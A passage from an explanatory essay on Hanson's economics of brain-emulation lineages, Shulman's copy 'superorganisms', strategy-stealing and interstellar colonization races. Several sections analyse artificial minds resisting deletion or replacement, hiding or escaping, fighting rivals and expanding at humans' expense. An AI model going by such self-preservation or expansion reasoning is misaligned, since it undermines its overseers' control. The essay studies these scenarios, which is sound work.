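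Hanson's later work gives some reason to doubt that this lead would last. Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Inequality* recalls his earlier finding that the first-mover advantage appears to have shrunk with each great economic transition, from foraging to farming to industry. In Hanson (2016), *The Age of Em*, he expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to copy people at the peak of their careers, while later scans would copy young people, who learn more easily. He also expects minds to become inflexible after a few centuries of experience. At a thousand times human speed, which he considers typical, a mind would gain three centuries of experience in less than four months. An early lineage could start again from its first backup, but that backup would be middle-aged.

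### How people who refuse could still become richer

Hanson expected total wealth to rise as wages fell, because more workers produce more. People who refused to copy themselves could therefore lose most of their wages and still end up richer, if they owned enough of the assets that the copies made more valuable, including land, company shares and loans to uploads.

To illustrate with the lawyers, suppose that the investors who financed each copy keep 2 of the 12 it earns as profit, and that the 990 lawyers who make no copies own all of these investments in equal shares. If employment rises with the inverse square of the wage, the copies bring in about 137,000 a year in profit, or 138 for each of the 990. With their own wages of 12, these lawyers now have an income of 150 instead of 100, although they have shrunk from 99 percent of the profession to 1.4 percent.

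If employment rises only with the inverse square root, the investments pay each of them less than 4, and their income falls to about 16. Most of the benefit goes to clients, who get almost three times as much legal work for about a third of what they used to spend. To share in that gain, the lawyers would need to have owned part of their clients' businesses. Hanson therefore advised people to diversify, for example by buying mutual funds and real estate or by selling a fraction of their future wages. He recognised that tax laws might discourage this, and that some people would fail to diversify and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

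Someone who owned only their ability to work would be much worse off. Hanson told io9 that most humans would need other assets to survive, and that those without them might or might not receive charity. So even if the new wealth could make nearly everyone better off, who actually gained would depend on who owned what beforehand.

Owners would also need their property to stay safe. Hanson compared a revolt by uploads to short people killing everyone tall. Short people have tall friends, and they know that another group could be attacked next. He thought violence was more likely between groups that lived apart, so he advised letting uploads live, work and borrow among humans. The comparison is reassuring only while the groups stay mixed, which would be difficult if most uploads lived a thousand times faster than their human neighbours.

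People who refused to copy themselves could grow richer and still hold a shrinking share of resources. Hanson expected this to happen to uploads who were very shy about copying, because copies would often be among the best investments available, but he also expected reckless copiers to lose out in the long run. Overcoming Bias' *Future Wealth Inequity* describes another possibility, in which some uploads spend their wealth on copies while others hoard and reinvest it. A patient hoarder's share of the population could then fall almost to zero while their share of the wealth rose.

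### Why a thousand people might be enough

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls uploads "ems" and lineages "clans". He expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of renting hardware by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Most wages would then go to the 1,000 most productive clans. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he thinks the originals of these clans would provide all the variety the economy needs, with perhaps billions or trillions of copies of each.

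The 1994 argument is mainly about who would accept the lowest wage, while the book focuses more on who does the best work. The book largely takes willingness for granted. In a passage quoted by Econlib, it assumes that enough uploads are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organised to avoid competing. Employers then choose among these uploads by how much work they get for their money.

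An employer with a thousand programming jobs to fill now has to hire many programmers who are merely good, because each excellent one can fill only one job. With uploads, the employer could copy one excellent programmer a thousand times. Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best* calculates that the best person at a task, out of almost eight billion people in the world, should be about six standard deviations above average. Copying would also remove most of the extra pay that scarce skills now earn. An uploaded lawyer and an uploaded janitor would need similar hardware, so Hanson expects employers to hire more lawyers, relative to janitors, than they do today.

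Not everyone would agree to be copied, but the best of those who did would still be highly skilled. If skill is normally distributed and unrelated to willingness, the best person among eight billion is about 6.3 standard deviations above average. If only 1 percent are willing, the best of those 80 million is about 5.6 above. If only one person in a million is willing, the best of those 8,000 is about 3.7 above. These figures probably overstate how well a search would work, since real jobs require several skills and nobody has a reliable way to rank eight billion people on any of them.

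Training costs add to the advantage of large lineages. Hanson told io9 that the wage for each type of job would fall to the sum of the hardware cost, the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, and the extra payoff needed to persuade two productive uploads to compete for that work. If hardware costs 9, training costs 10,000 and the extra payoff is 2, a lineage with 10,000 copies can work for 12, as in the lawyer example. A lineage with only 100 copies would need 111, so a small newcomer would have to be far more productive or find someone to pay for its training.

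Hanson also thought reputation would favour familiar lineages. In the same Overcoming Bias post on inequality, he predicted that people would prefer to deal with the few hundred types they knew well, and that a few lineages would dominate each occupation as a few firms dominate most product categories. He cited a study of the market shares of 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods. In 83 percent of the categories with a statistically significant estimate, a few large firms held most of the market, though no brand held more than 75 percent. He guessed that most uploads would come from a few hundred lineages and that probably none would make up more than a third of the population. A lineage could stay below a third even if it supplied 75 percent of the lawyers, because lawyers would be a small part of the workforce. But brands owe some of their market share to advertising and shelf space,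 so they are weak evidence about how many kinds of mind an economy would use.

Competition may not push wages down to the cost of hardware. The most productive lineage can charge more than its rivals, by up to its productivity advantage over the second best, as long as its members don't undercut one another. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that they would, because a copy about to lose its machine would rather take a lower wage than be switched off. Hanson replied that lineages would pay for their members' training and marketing in return for a contractual share of their wages, and that lineages without such contracts would go bankrupt. The reader doubted that a contract could bind a mind that had nothing to lose. If the reader was right, the winning copies would be poorer than Hanson expected, but they would still come from the same lineages.

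### Hanson's debate with Hughes

The best-known attack on the 1994 paper came from the bioethicist James Hughes, who called its future a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). When Hanson and Hughes (2006) debated the paper by email, Hanson objected that he had been forecasting what would happen under light regulation, not recommending it. He said economists usually start with the simplest case and then ask how various policies would change it.

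Hughes asked why the policies came last. He argued that wages depend on minimum wages, taxes and safety laws as well as the supply of labour. A society with uploads could limit the working week to 50 hours, protect collective bargaining and require uploads to spend at least 30 percent of their processing time on their own enrichment. If population pressure still threatened to select for workers who would accept any conditions, the society could limit reproduction directly. Hughes did not consider this unjust, because he believed only existing people have rights.

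Hanson replied that keeping wages far above the cost of making uploads would prevent the vast majority of uploads from ever existing. Hughes agreed, and compared this with laws that sent children to school instead of to work, which gave parents less financial reason to have children. But they disagreed about whether preventing those uploads was a loss. Hanson thought that creating someone with a life worth living was good, and that preventing many such lives therefore counted against a policy, though not decisively. Hughes thought nobody had an obligation to create them.

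Hanson added that high wages alone would not stop selection, and that governments would also have to limit the number of copies of each upload. The lawyer example supports him. With a perfectly enforced minimum wage of 50, there are 4,000 jobs in the inverse-square case, and the ten willing lineages still fill 75 percent of them. In the inverse-square-root case there are about 1,400 jobs, and the ten lineages fill 30 percent. A minimum wage can therefore keep copies out of poverty while still letting their lineages become the majority.

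They also argued about whether governments could enforce such rules. Hanson imagined an upload named John Smith whose business needs 10,000 workers. Hardware costs $1 a year for each upload, and the legal wage is $100 a year. Legal employees would cost Smith $1 million a year. Ten thousand secret copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and they would probably not report him. To catch him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run uploads efficiently. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages above ten times their unregulated level, and even a tenfold increase might bring them to only $10 a year.

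Hughes answered that people evade every law, and that societies respond by improving enforcement. He said he broke the speed limit every day and had got only two tickets in ten years, but that trackers in cars could make enforcement cheap if voters wanted it. The same might be true of monitoring computers, though he accepted that this would reduce privacy. Hanson's example also depends on the size of the gap between legal and unregulated wages. If the legal wage were $2, Smith would save at most $10,000 a year, and hiding 10,000 uploads might not be worth the trouble.

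Hughes favoured redistribution from rich to poor, but Hanson pressed him to say who the poor would be. In the inverse-square case, each willing lawyer's lineage has more than 6,800 members, who earn 12 each and about 82,000 together. Each member is poorer than a lawyer who never made a copy and lives on investments, but the lineage as a whole is far richer. Hughes thought this was also a serious problem for democracy, and suggested a legislature with one house representing personalities and another representing bodies.

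The novelist David Brin, commenting on the debate, defended Hanson's decision to study the unregulated case first but questioned whether the world of uploads had to favour fast copying. He compared Hanson's scenario to the early sea, where organisms released huge numbers of offspring and most died. On land, more complicated conditions favoured animals that raised a few young with great care, and Brin suggested that people could design the uploads' world to do the same. This would be harder with copyable minds, because a lineage could raise one member carefully and then make a million copies of it. Brin's proposal would work only if conditions changed so quickly, or varied so much from place to place, that each new mind needed its own upbringing.

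Hanson and Hughes eventually agreed that high wages for uploads would require global governance. Otherwise, a single country that allowed cheap copies could attract employers from countries that regulated them, and the willing lineages could grow there.

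## Which preferences selection rewards, and what happens when everyone shares them

A lineage's wages determine how many copies it can support today, and what its members do with any surplus determines how many it can support later. Hanson argued that minds that copied themselves just because they liked having copies would become more numerous for a while, then fall behind in numbers and wealth. He expected selection over many rounds of copying to favour minds that sought the highest long-term return for their lineage, whether it came from copies, new skills or rest.

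Suppose two lineages, the investors and the enthusiasts, each start with 100 units of wealth. The investors run one mind for every 10 units, and their wealth grows by 10 percent a year. The enthusiasts run one mind for every unit, but many of these minds earn less than they cost, so the lineage's wealth grows by 4 percent a year. The enthusiasts start with 100 minds and the investors with 10, and the enthusiasts have more minds for the first 41 years. By then each lineage has about 500 minds, but the investors are ten times as rich. After another 41 years, the investors outnumber the enthusiasts ten to one.

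Hanson therefore expected minds to give up only the spending that did not pay for itself, rather than to become as poor as possible. A week's holiday takes up about 2 percent of a year, so selection would favour minds that took it if it raised the year's output by 5 percent, but minds that kept working if it raised output by only 1 percent. Hanson thought the desire for children might be the hardest to change, even though a child would rarely be as good an investment as another copy of a trained adult.

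### Saving for later generations

Hanson cited the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart for the idea that selection favours the largest sustainable population. Their paper *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990) models an economy in steady growth, with limited resources and a population whose size depends on people's choices. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that give the greatest biological fitness within those limits, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

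The people who remain also save at what economists call the golden rule rate, which *Natural selection and saving* (Collins 2013) explains as the saving rate that allows the highest steady consumption across generations. In a standard growth model where capital earns a third of income, that rate is one third. A population that saves only a tenth of its income has too few machines and consumes about 26 percent less than it could. One that saves 60 percent has plenty of machines but spends so much of its income maintaining and adding to them that it consumes about 20 percent less than it could. If the population always grows until people are near subsistence, higher sustainable consumption supports more people, so those who save at the golden rule rate end up more numerous.

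The survivors in Hansson and Stuart's model act as if they were adding up the well-being of every generation, with equal weight on each. Real people do not seem to save this way. Collins notes that saving in rich Western countries is well below the golden rule, while saving in Asian countries is closer to it and by some accounts above it. One possible reason is that Hansson and Stuart assumed, wrongly, that parents and children are genetically identical. That assumption is nearly right for copyable minds, so the model may describe them better than it describes people.

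### Patience when descendants are exact copies

The anthropologist Alan Rogers worked out what happens without that assumption. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, imagined a mother who can give up a small benefit so that her daughter receives one on reaching the same age. A daughter carries only half of her mother's genes. A gene that inclined mothers to make this trade would therefore spread only if the daughter gained more than twice what the mother lost. A generation lasts about 29 years, and a sum that doubles in 29 years grows by about 2.4 percent a year. In general,

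interest rate = ln(1/r) / T + p

where r is the fraction of genes that parent and child share, T is the length of a generation and p is the growth rate of the population. Population growth matters because one extra birth makes up a smaller fraction of a larger population.

Rogers assumed that human preferences had already reached equilibrium, so no mutation affecting patience could spread. He also assumed that the benefits were small and brief and affected only survival, that mother and daughter were equally wealthy at the same age, and that the human population had barely grown for most of its history. His result was close to the long-term interest rates he knew of, although one match with a rough average is weak evidence. It also fits the low saving that Collins describes. Under the golden rule, the interest rate equals the economy's growth rate, so people who demand an extra 2.4 percent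 a year will save less than the rule requires.

For an exact copy, r is 1 and the first term disappears. A mind shaped by this kind of selection would care as much about a benefit to its copy as about the same benefit to itself, and it would discount delayed benefits only because of population growth. If the population were doubling every month, a benefit that arrived a month late would have to be twice as large to be worth the same. Making more copies would offer that return, so a lineage that invested in anything slower would become a smaller share of the population. Once the population stopped growing, the required return would fall to zero, and lineages that invested for the distant future would do best. This is consistent with Hanson's view that minds eager to copy themselves would lead early and lose later.

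Age would also matter less. Rogers calculated that a 20-year-old woman should discount a benefit due at age 40 to about 53 percent of its face value, partly because she will have fewer childbearing years left by then. An upload could make copies at any age, or start again from a backup, so it would have less reason to prefer earlier benefits.

### Investors who outlast the others

Selection can also act on wealth without anyone being born or dying, because investors who earn more or spend less come to own more of the market. *Evolution and Market Behavior* (Lawrence Blume and David Easley, 1992) models investors who follow fixed rules for how much to save and how to divide their savings among risky assets, and who reinvest what they earn. According to Hanson's summary in *Evolved Preferences* (1997), the process favours investors who are as patient as possible, whose beliefs are closest to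 the truth, and who have logarithmic utility, meaning that they value every doubling of their wealth equally.

Patience has the same effect as the higher interest rate in Hardin's imaginary bank. If one investor spends 1 percent of their wealth each year and an otherwise equal rival spends 3 percent, the thriftier one holds 99 percent of their combined wealth after about 230 years. Accurate beliefs have a similar effect. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and two investors bet all their money on every toss, each splitting it between heads and tails to match the odds they believe. One splits it 60 to 40 and the other 50 to 50. The better-informed investor gains on the other by about 2 percent a toss, and is typically ten times as rich after about 114 tosses.

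These results depend on the details of the market. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, report that competitive markets select for correct beliefs when investors can trade against every risk, all discount the future equally, and total consumption stays within bounds. If investors in such a market also plan their own saving, their attitude to risk no longer determines who survives, so the case for logarithmic utility depends partly on the fixed saving rules of the 1992 model. Selection for correct beliefs can fail when some risks have no market, when consumption grows too quickly, or when patience and beliefs are correlated. For example, optimists who are also the most patient investors can outlast realists who spend more. An upload boom could easily make consumption grow too quickly, and a new copy might find nobody willing to insure it against losing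 its machine.

Hanson nevertheless used this work to predict a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", in contrast to the impatient, risk-loving young men of science fiction. A Bayesian revises beliefs by the rules of probability. His prediction about risk needs an important qualification, because copies can take a gamble many times at once.

### A gamble for one investor and for many copies

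Suppose a mind can make the same bet every round. Half the time its stake triples, and half the time it loses the stake. An investor who stakes a fraction f multiplies their wealth by 1 + 2f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Wins and losses are about equally common in the long run, so wealth typically grows each round by a factor of

√((1 + 2f)(1 − f))

Long-run growth is highest, at about 6 percent a round, when f, the share of wealth staked, is 25 percent. An investor with logarithmic utility would choose this stake. Staking half gives no growth, because a win doubles the investor's wealth and a loss halves it. Staking everything gives the highest average wealth, but the investor loses it all at the first loss, and only one investor in 1,024 gets through ten rounds.

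Now suppose a mind stakes everything it has, including its machine, and uses its winnings to fund copies. After a win there are three minds, and after a loss there are none. Each copy then makes its own bet, with luck that doesn't depend on how the others do. Let q be the probability that the lineage eventually dies out. The founder loses at once half the time. Otherwise there are three copies, and all three of their lineages must die out, so

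q = ½ + ½q³

The solution is about 0.618, so the lineage has about a 62 percent chance of dying out. Otherwise, it grows by half each round on average. After 20 rounds, a careful investor typically has a little over three times their starting wealth, while a bold founder has about 3,300 descendants on average, counting the founders who have none. Starting with ten bold minds instead of one cuts the risk of extinction to less than 1 percent.

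The lineage can survive because each copy's luck is independent. If they all shared the same luck, one bad round would destroy the whole lineage, however large it had become.

| Fraction staked | Typical growth per round if all copies share the same luck | Growth per round if each copy has its own luck |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 100% | The first loss destroys the lineage | 50% |

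The last column assumes that a lineage is large enough for its members' luck to average out, and that it divides its wealth equally among them after each round. Selection would then favour minds that take large independent risks but avoid any risk that could hit all of them together. Copies of one mind could find shared risks difficult to avoid, because they think alike and might all buy the same shares or trust the same faulty machine.

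Hanson expected selection to change how minds felt about death, by favouring those who took the loss of a copy lightly. A copy might take on a project that would pay very well if it succeeded, but would probably fail and leave the copy unable to pay for its machine. Many people would refuse, because they would see failure as death. Others might see it as losing only their memories since they were last copied, much like drinking too much and forgetting a party.

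He also wrote that selection should make minds roughly risk-neutral in the long run, up to a limit near the world's total wealth, and that this implied roughly logarithmic values over short periods. Without that limit, an investor who stakes everything for 100 rounds has an average result of about 4 × 10¹⁷ times the original stake. All of that average comes from the roughly one-in-10³⁰ chance of winning every round, and the prize for doing so would exceed the world's wealth. If winnings cannot exceed that wealth, careful betting does better over enough rounds.

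### When every mind has a long-run goal

Patience, accurate beliefs and sensible risk-taking are useful for almost any purpose. A mind that wants to build cathedrals 500 years from now benefits from them as much as one that wants to fill the world with copies of itself. The main reply to the claim that willing copiers would dominate is based on this point.

The strategy-stealing reply takes its name from an argument about games. In a symmetrical game where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) applied the idea to competition for influence over the long-run future. He asked whether people whose AI systems had the same goals as they did could keep their share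 of influence against AI systems with other goals. If strategy-stealing holds, they can use whatever strategy works best for their rivals and decide later what to do with the resources.

Suppose that each of the thousand uploads, 990 of whom dislike copying themselves, also has a project for the year 500 that matters more to them than this dislike. One wants cathedrals and another wants operas. Copying is the best investment available, so all thousand copy themselves at the same rate. The growth gap is zero, so the ten uploads who wanted copies from the start gain no advantage over the others. Each lineage still owns a thousandth of the resources in year 500 and can spend them on its project.

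Strategy-stealing protects each goal's share of resources, but it doesn't stop wages from falling. The future opera-lover's copies may spend most of five centuries drafting contracts for very little pay. A mind that cares how its copies live in the meantime has a reason not to adopt the strategy, and its share of resources may shrink as a result.

The assumption also applies only to goals that can be postponed. Suppose a mind sets aside 30 percent of its wealth for present pleasures and invests the rest for the long term. Its long-run project loses 30 percent of its resources once, and the remainder grows as fast as everyone else's investments. If the mind instead spends an extra 1 percent of its wealth every year, its share compared with the others halves about every 69 years. Selection would still reduce the influence of minds that keep spending on the present. It would stop only once minds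 equally willing to wait held all the remaining resources.

### Values that make some strategies costly

Even minds with long-run goals may be unable to use every strategy. A mind may refuse to lie, steal or threaten, while a rival with no such rule does whatever works. The most effective strategy may also cause the harm the mind wants to prevent. If the cheapest workers are copies who suffer, a lineage that wants to reduce suffering must either pay more for labour or cause suffering now in the hope of preventing more later.

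Protecting others can be expensive too. Some minds might want to keep biological humans safe, and humans need food, air and a narrow range of temperatures. The cost need not grow with the economy. Looking after a fixed number of people might take 10 percent of a lineage's income at first and 0.01 percent after its income had grown a thousandfold. Threats are harder to deal with, because a rival could demand concessions by threatening the humans even if feeding and housing them had become very cheap.

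Lineages also have to make sure that their descendants keep the same goals. Checking a copy against its original cannot prevent changes that come later, through learning. A mind that has saved for 500 years to build cathedrals may come to enjoy saving and lose interest in cathedrals. A lineage that doesn't care what its descendants want can skip the checking, and so may grow faster, but its original goal would not be preserved because its descendants could end up wanting almost anything. Minds that had come to want growth for its own sake would probably benefit.

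A lineage that stops to think about what it really values, or whether its strategy is safe, may lose to one that acts at once. It may also be easier to persuade people to adopt some goals than others, even if the holders of those goals invest no better.

How much each of these differences matters depends on whether the loss it causes recurs. If scruples reduce a lineage's wealth by 10 percent once, it keeps 90 percent of the share it would otherwise have had. If they slow its growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, its share falls by half relative to its rivals' about every 700 years. A small recurring loss may therefore matter little in a short competition but leave a lineage with almost no share in one that lasts 10,000 years.

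Minds with bad values can face disadvantages too. A cruel lineage might have rules it refused to break or dependants it wanted to protect, and other minds might be less willing to lend to it or work with it. Some possible sets of values very likely have an advantage over others at times, but strategy-stealing requires only that no competitor that actually appears has a large and lasting one. The most serious challenge to that claim comes from minds that want only to expand. People who discuss the far future sometimes call such values locust-like.

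For much of the competition, a locust-like mind can behave just like a patient opera-lover, because both invest in whatever grows fastest. They differ when the opera-lover starts spending on operas, or when expansion requires destroying something the opera-lover wanted to use. A locust-like mind also differs from Hanson's enthusiast, who makes too many copies too early. A mind that wanted the most long-run expansion would avoid that mistake.

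### The race to settle the stars

Destroying resources might be an advantage in a race for new territory. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who send small craft, called seeds, to distant stars. A seed that survives the journey starts a colony, which grows and sends out its own seeds. In the model, nobody can travel faster than light, technology has stopped improving, and an unclaimed star belongs to whoever gets there first. Each colony makes its own decisions, and the colonists' values vary enough for selection to work on them. The wave of colonization has travelled for so long that selection determines who is at the front.

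Suppose two seeds from each star at the front survive on average. Some colonists could accept fewer surviving seeds in return for leaving earlier or flying faster, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. Colonists could keep making this exchange until they had no growth left to give up, so at a stable front only one seed from each star survives on average, however many they launch.

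Colonists at the front could launch an enormous number of seeds. Suppose only one seed in a trillion survives the journey. If sturdier seeds halved the risk over each stretch of the route, one in a million would survive. Each sturdy seed would then be worth a million ordinary ones, and the colonists would devote almost any amount of resources to building one. Hanson found that they would wait indefinitely for the returns on an investment, as long as those returns kept up with the moving wave, so they would not be impatient in the usual sense. But they would have no interest in building a lasting civilisation at any star, and those who fell behind would hurry to catch up.

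Hanson compared the colonization front to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists at the front would want only resources that supported rapid growth, and gathering most of a star's light or extracting much of its mass might take them too long. They could therefore leave a great deal behind, and slower colonists might use it. Hanson calculated that a second wave from the same starting point, travelling at 79 percent of the first wave's speed, would have reached about half of the first wave's volume. He acknowledged that he had barely considered such slower waves. If they are possible, minds that prefer slower expansion could still hold large resources behind the frontier.

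Selection in the model also takes many generations to work. *The Great Filter*, another essay on colonisation, uses Hansson and Stuart's result to argue that colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to replicate would be outnumbered.

*Space races* points out that settlements in Hanson's model are close together, which allows many generations. If colonists flew directly to distant galaxies, selection would have few generations in which to change what they wanted.

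Minds that hope to use the stars can also copy the racers' strategy. They can expand at nearly full speed, carry instructions about what to do later, and start using their resources only when there is little left to claim. The instructions would take up very little space compared with the engines, fuel and navigation data. If they slowed a craft by one part in a trillion, it would fall behind by only a hundredth of a light-year over a journey of 10 billion light-years.

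Geometry shows how small the penalty has to be. Suppose two civilisations start 10 light-years apart at the same time, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If one is slower by a small fraction ε, the faster one eventually surrounds it, leaving it a sphere with a radius of about 5/ε light-years. Suppose also that neither can travel more than 10 billion light-years, and ignore the expansion of space.

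| Speed penalty | Radius of the slower civilisation's sphere | Its share of the reachable volume |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years | Almost half |
| One part in two billion | 10 billion light-years | About 31% |
| 1 percent | About 500 light-years | Almost nothing |

Carrying instructions would therefore put a mind at almost no disadvantage, but refusing to burn whole galaxies for an extra 1 percent of speed would make it lose nearly everything. Nobody knows whether burning a galaxy would add that much speed. If spacecraft can get close to the speed of light with modest resources, burning more would add little, and patient minds could keep up without destroying much.

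Patient minds also need the race for territory to end. If it never did, a mind that gave equal weight to every future year might never start its project, because waiting a little longer would always bring more resources. The expansion of the universe sets a limit by carrying distant galaxies out of reach. As fewer unclaimed galaxies remain, burning resources for speed gains less, and minds with other goals can stop racing.

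### Races that everyone would rather stop

Some races continue even though all the competitors dislike them. Suppose two civilisations can reach 1,000 galaxies between them. If both expand slowly, each settles 500 and can use them all. If both race, each still settles 500 but burns 200 for speed and has 300 left. If only one races, it settles 900, burns 200 and has 700 left, while the other gets 100. Whatever the other does, each ends up with more by racing, yet both would prefer 500 usable galaxies to 300. An agreement to expand slowly would make both better off if each could trust the other to keep it. Arms races often have the same structure.

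Suppose one civilisation cares only about how many galaxies it settles, and doesn't mind burning them. An equal agreement gives it 500, the same as a race, so it has no reason to sign. The other civilisation could still offer it 600 in return for going slowly. The expansionist would then settle 100 more galaxies than in a race, and the other would have 400 to use instead of 300. So a desire for territory doesn't rule out a bargain if each side can make the other keep its promises.

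If a civilisation values expanding as fast as possible for its own sake, extra galaxies later cannot compensate it for slowing down. If other civilisations slowed down as a gesture of goodwill, they would only let it claim more. Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of personalities among our descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinated their behaviour during a crucial era. Coordination among the other civilisations could still help, but they would have to contain the fast expander because they could not persuade it to stop.

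How much the others must do to contain racers depends on whether defence is easier than attack. An attacker must carry its weapons across the long distances between stars. If a settled civilisation can hold its territory with a small fraction of its resources, a racer can take only what nobody has claimed yet. If attack is easier, the others must keep matching the racer's weapons, even if that means using resources they were saving for other projects. The alternative is to stop racers from multiplying, which requires enforcement while they are still few.

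## Copies that act as one group

The cartel of ten willing lawyers was unstable because any member could profit by secretly making one more copy. A member that cared more about the group's aims than about its own income would have no reason to cheat. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that selection among uploads would favour superorganisms, groups whose members are loyal enough to accept their own deletion if that serves the group.

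### What a group gains by deleting copies

People work much better at some times than at others, and they can't work while asleep. An upload could save its state regularly and find which saved state worked best. For each short task, the group would start a copy from that state, delete it when the task was done and give the machine to another fresh copy. For a longer job, one copy could read the files and save its state again, and later copies could start from there.

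Shulman thought that using copies at their peak might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. Suppose an ordinary upload works 8 hours in 24 and averages 70 percent of its best pace. It produces about 23 percent of what copies at their peak could produce on the same machine, so a group of those copies would do about 4.3 times as much work. If each copy spends a quarter of its time reading about the task, the group does only about 3.2 times as much. Hanson made a similar estimate in *The Age of Em*. He expected copies that last a day or less to do most of the work and to cut costs by a factor of two or three.

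Better training could raise output repeatedly, whereas using peak states raises it only once. A group could train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, use the best as the template for the next round and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most alterations to impair copies or make them mentally ill, but a few to make them more productive.

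Identical copies would be ideal subjects for such experiments, since any difference in their results must come from the training or from chance. Suppose the effects of 1,000 training methods on output vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best method should raise output by about 6.5 percent. If luck accounts for half the variation in test scores, the method that scores highest would raise output by about 4.6 percent on average. Fifteen rounds of testing and adopting the top scorer would nearly double output, provided the methods found in each round were equally good. Rivals could imitate some of these methods, but a method that worked on only one mind would be useless to other lineages.

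Deletion could also keep the group's values stable. The group would examine a saved copy with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of its software. Every copy made from that state would begin with the same loyalties, and the group would replace each one before experience could change those loyalties. Suppose each copy has a 5 percent chance per year of turning against the group. After ten years without replacement, about 4,000 of 10,000 copies would be disloyal. With weekly replacement, there would be about five at any time. However, the group would depend heavily on its original tests, because a saved copy that hid a grudge from the examiners would pass it on to every copy made from it.

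### Why a small advantage can be enough

Even small benefits of this kind would matter once competition had pushed wages down to subsistence. Suppose an upload costs 12 a year to run, and members of a superorganism do 10 percent more work than ordinary uploads on the same hardware.

| Pay for an ordinary upload's work | Ordinary upload's surplus | Superorganism member's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 98 |
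| 15 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 11.5 | −0.5 | 0.65 |

At a wage of 100, the group has 11 percent more to spend on new copies than ordinary uploads do. At 15 it has 50 percent more. At 12, ordinary uploads have nothing left to spend on copies, and below that they can't pay their rent. The group can keep expanding until the wage falls to about 10.9.

Shulman had raised this possibility two years earlier, in a 2008 post summarised by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] "Evicting" brain emulations*. The post argued that slightly improved uploads would outcompete older ones and take over their hardware. The evicted uploads would probably resent this, and could be dangerous to humans if they were smarter, faster and more united. Members of a superorganism would leave peacefully if a better version of their own group replaced them, but they might fight replacement by a rival group.

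The table applies to uploads that live on wages, not to those that own their machines. Shulman also assumed an unregulated market. He thought national regulation would be hard to sustain if economies doubled every few weeks, because a country that allowed superorganisms could soon outgrow the others.

He thought such a country would also be more willing to fight. If a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attackers, self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism could treat the losses as ordinary deletions and would need fewer than four doublings to restore its numbers. Those doublings would require new hardware, though, and the retaliation would presumably have wrecked many of the factories that make it. Hanson expected uploads to fear war's destruction even if they didn't fear death.

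### A lineage that holds back

A lineage that has paid for years of training experiments needs to recover the cost. If its improved copies multiply as fast as they can, competition among them lowers their wages, and their customers get most of the benefit. Software companies rely on copyright to deal with a similar problem. Shulman doubted that copyright would work as well for minds, because labour would make up a much larger fraction of business costs than any program does now, making it enormously tempting to pirate skilled minds. A superorganism could instead keep wages up by agreeing to make fewer copies.

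In the lawyer example, when employment rose with the inverse square of the wage, the ten willing lawyers did best by colluding to keep the wage at 23. A single lineage in their place could keep it there with about 17,900 copies and have about 197,000 a year left over.

Restraint is less profitable if other lineages can take the work. Suppose an ordinary rival will copy itself whenever the wage is above 12. Our lineage can then hold its market only by keeping the wage at 12 or slightly below. With a 10 percent productivity advantage, it can do this with about 62,000 copies and still earn almost 75,000 a year, enough to support more than 6,000 trainees in further experiments. Without discipline, its members would compete the wage down to 10.9 and leave nothing to invest.

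When copies act as one group, selection favors lineages that copy themselves quickly when there is a market to win and stop when another copy would cost the group more than it earned. Such a lineage may have fewer members but far more wealth than one that always copies to the limit. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* similarly predicts that, among human clones, patient clans with strong solidarity would invest in their next generation, while clans of short-sighted individualists would gradually die out.

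Even if each lineage controls its own members, the lineages still compete with each other. If two superorganisms are equally productive, neither can hold back without losing work to the other, and both may end up near subsistence. Shulman feared that they would then have to take risks with their own minds. Suppose a new alteration raises output by 5 percent but has a 1 percent chance of changing the group's values. A superorganism that refuses it may lose its market, but accepting a hundred such alterations would give it a 63 percent chance of at least one change in its values, and the members that eventually win might not want anything the founder wanted.

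### Why a copy might accept deletion

A group could delete its members whether they agreed or not. But a copy that dreaded deletion might work badly, hide or try to escape, so the group would do much better with members that were willing to be deleted.

Some copies might be willing to end because of what they believed about survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, such as shared memories and intentions, rather than strict personal identity. On this view, a copy that ends after an hour loses only an hour of memories, which is how Hanson expected most uploads to see it. The loss would be much greater for a copy that had lived apart for 20 years.

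Shulman also cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. As Shulman recognised, this is only partial support, because the person who steps out of the machine remembers stepping in, whereas the other copies that outlive a deleted worker remember nothing of its last hour.

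Other minds might believe that deletion is death and accept it anyway. Shulman suggested that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies of her could carry on her projects. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* imagines honour codes under which failed members die to free resources for their clan. The content of the shared values matters, as a reader of Hanson's blog pointed out, because copies that all put the individual first won't form a superorganism.

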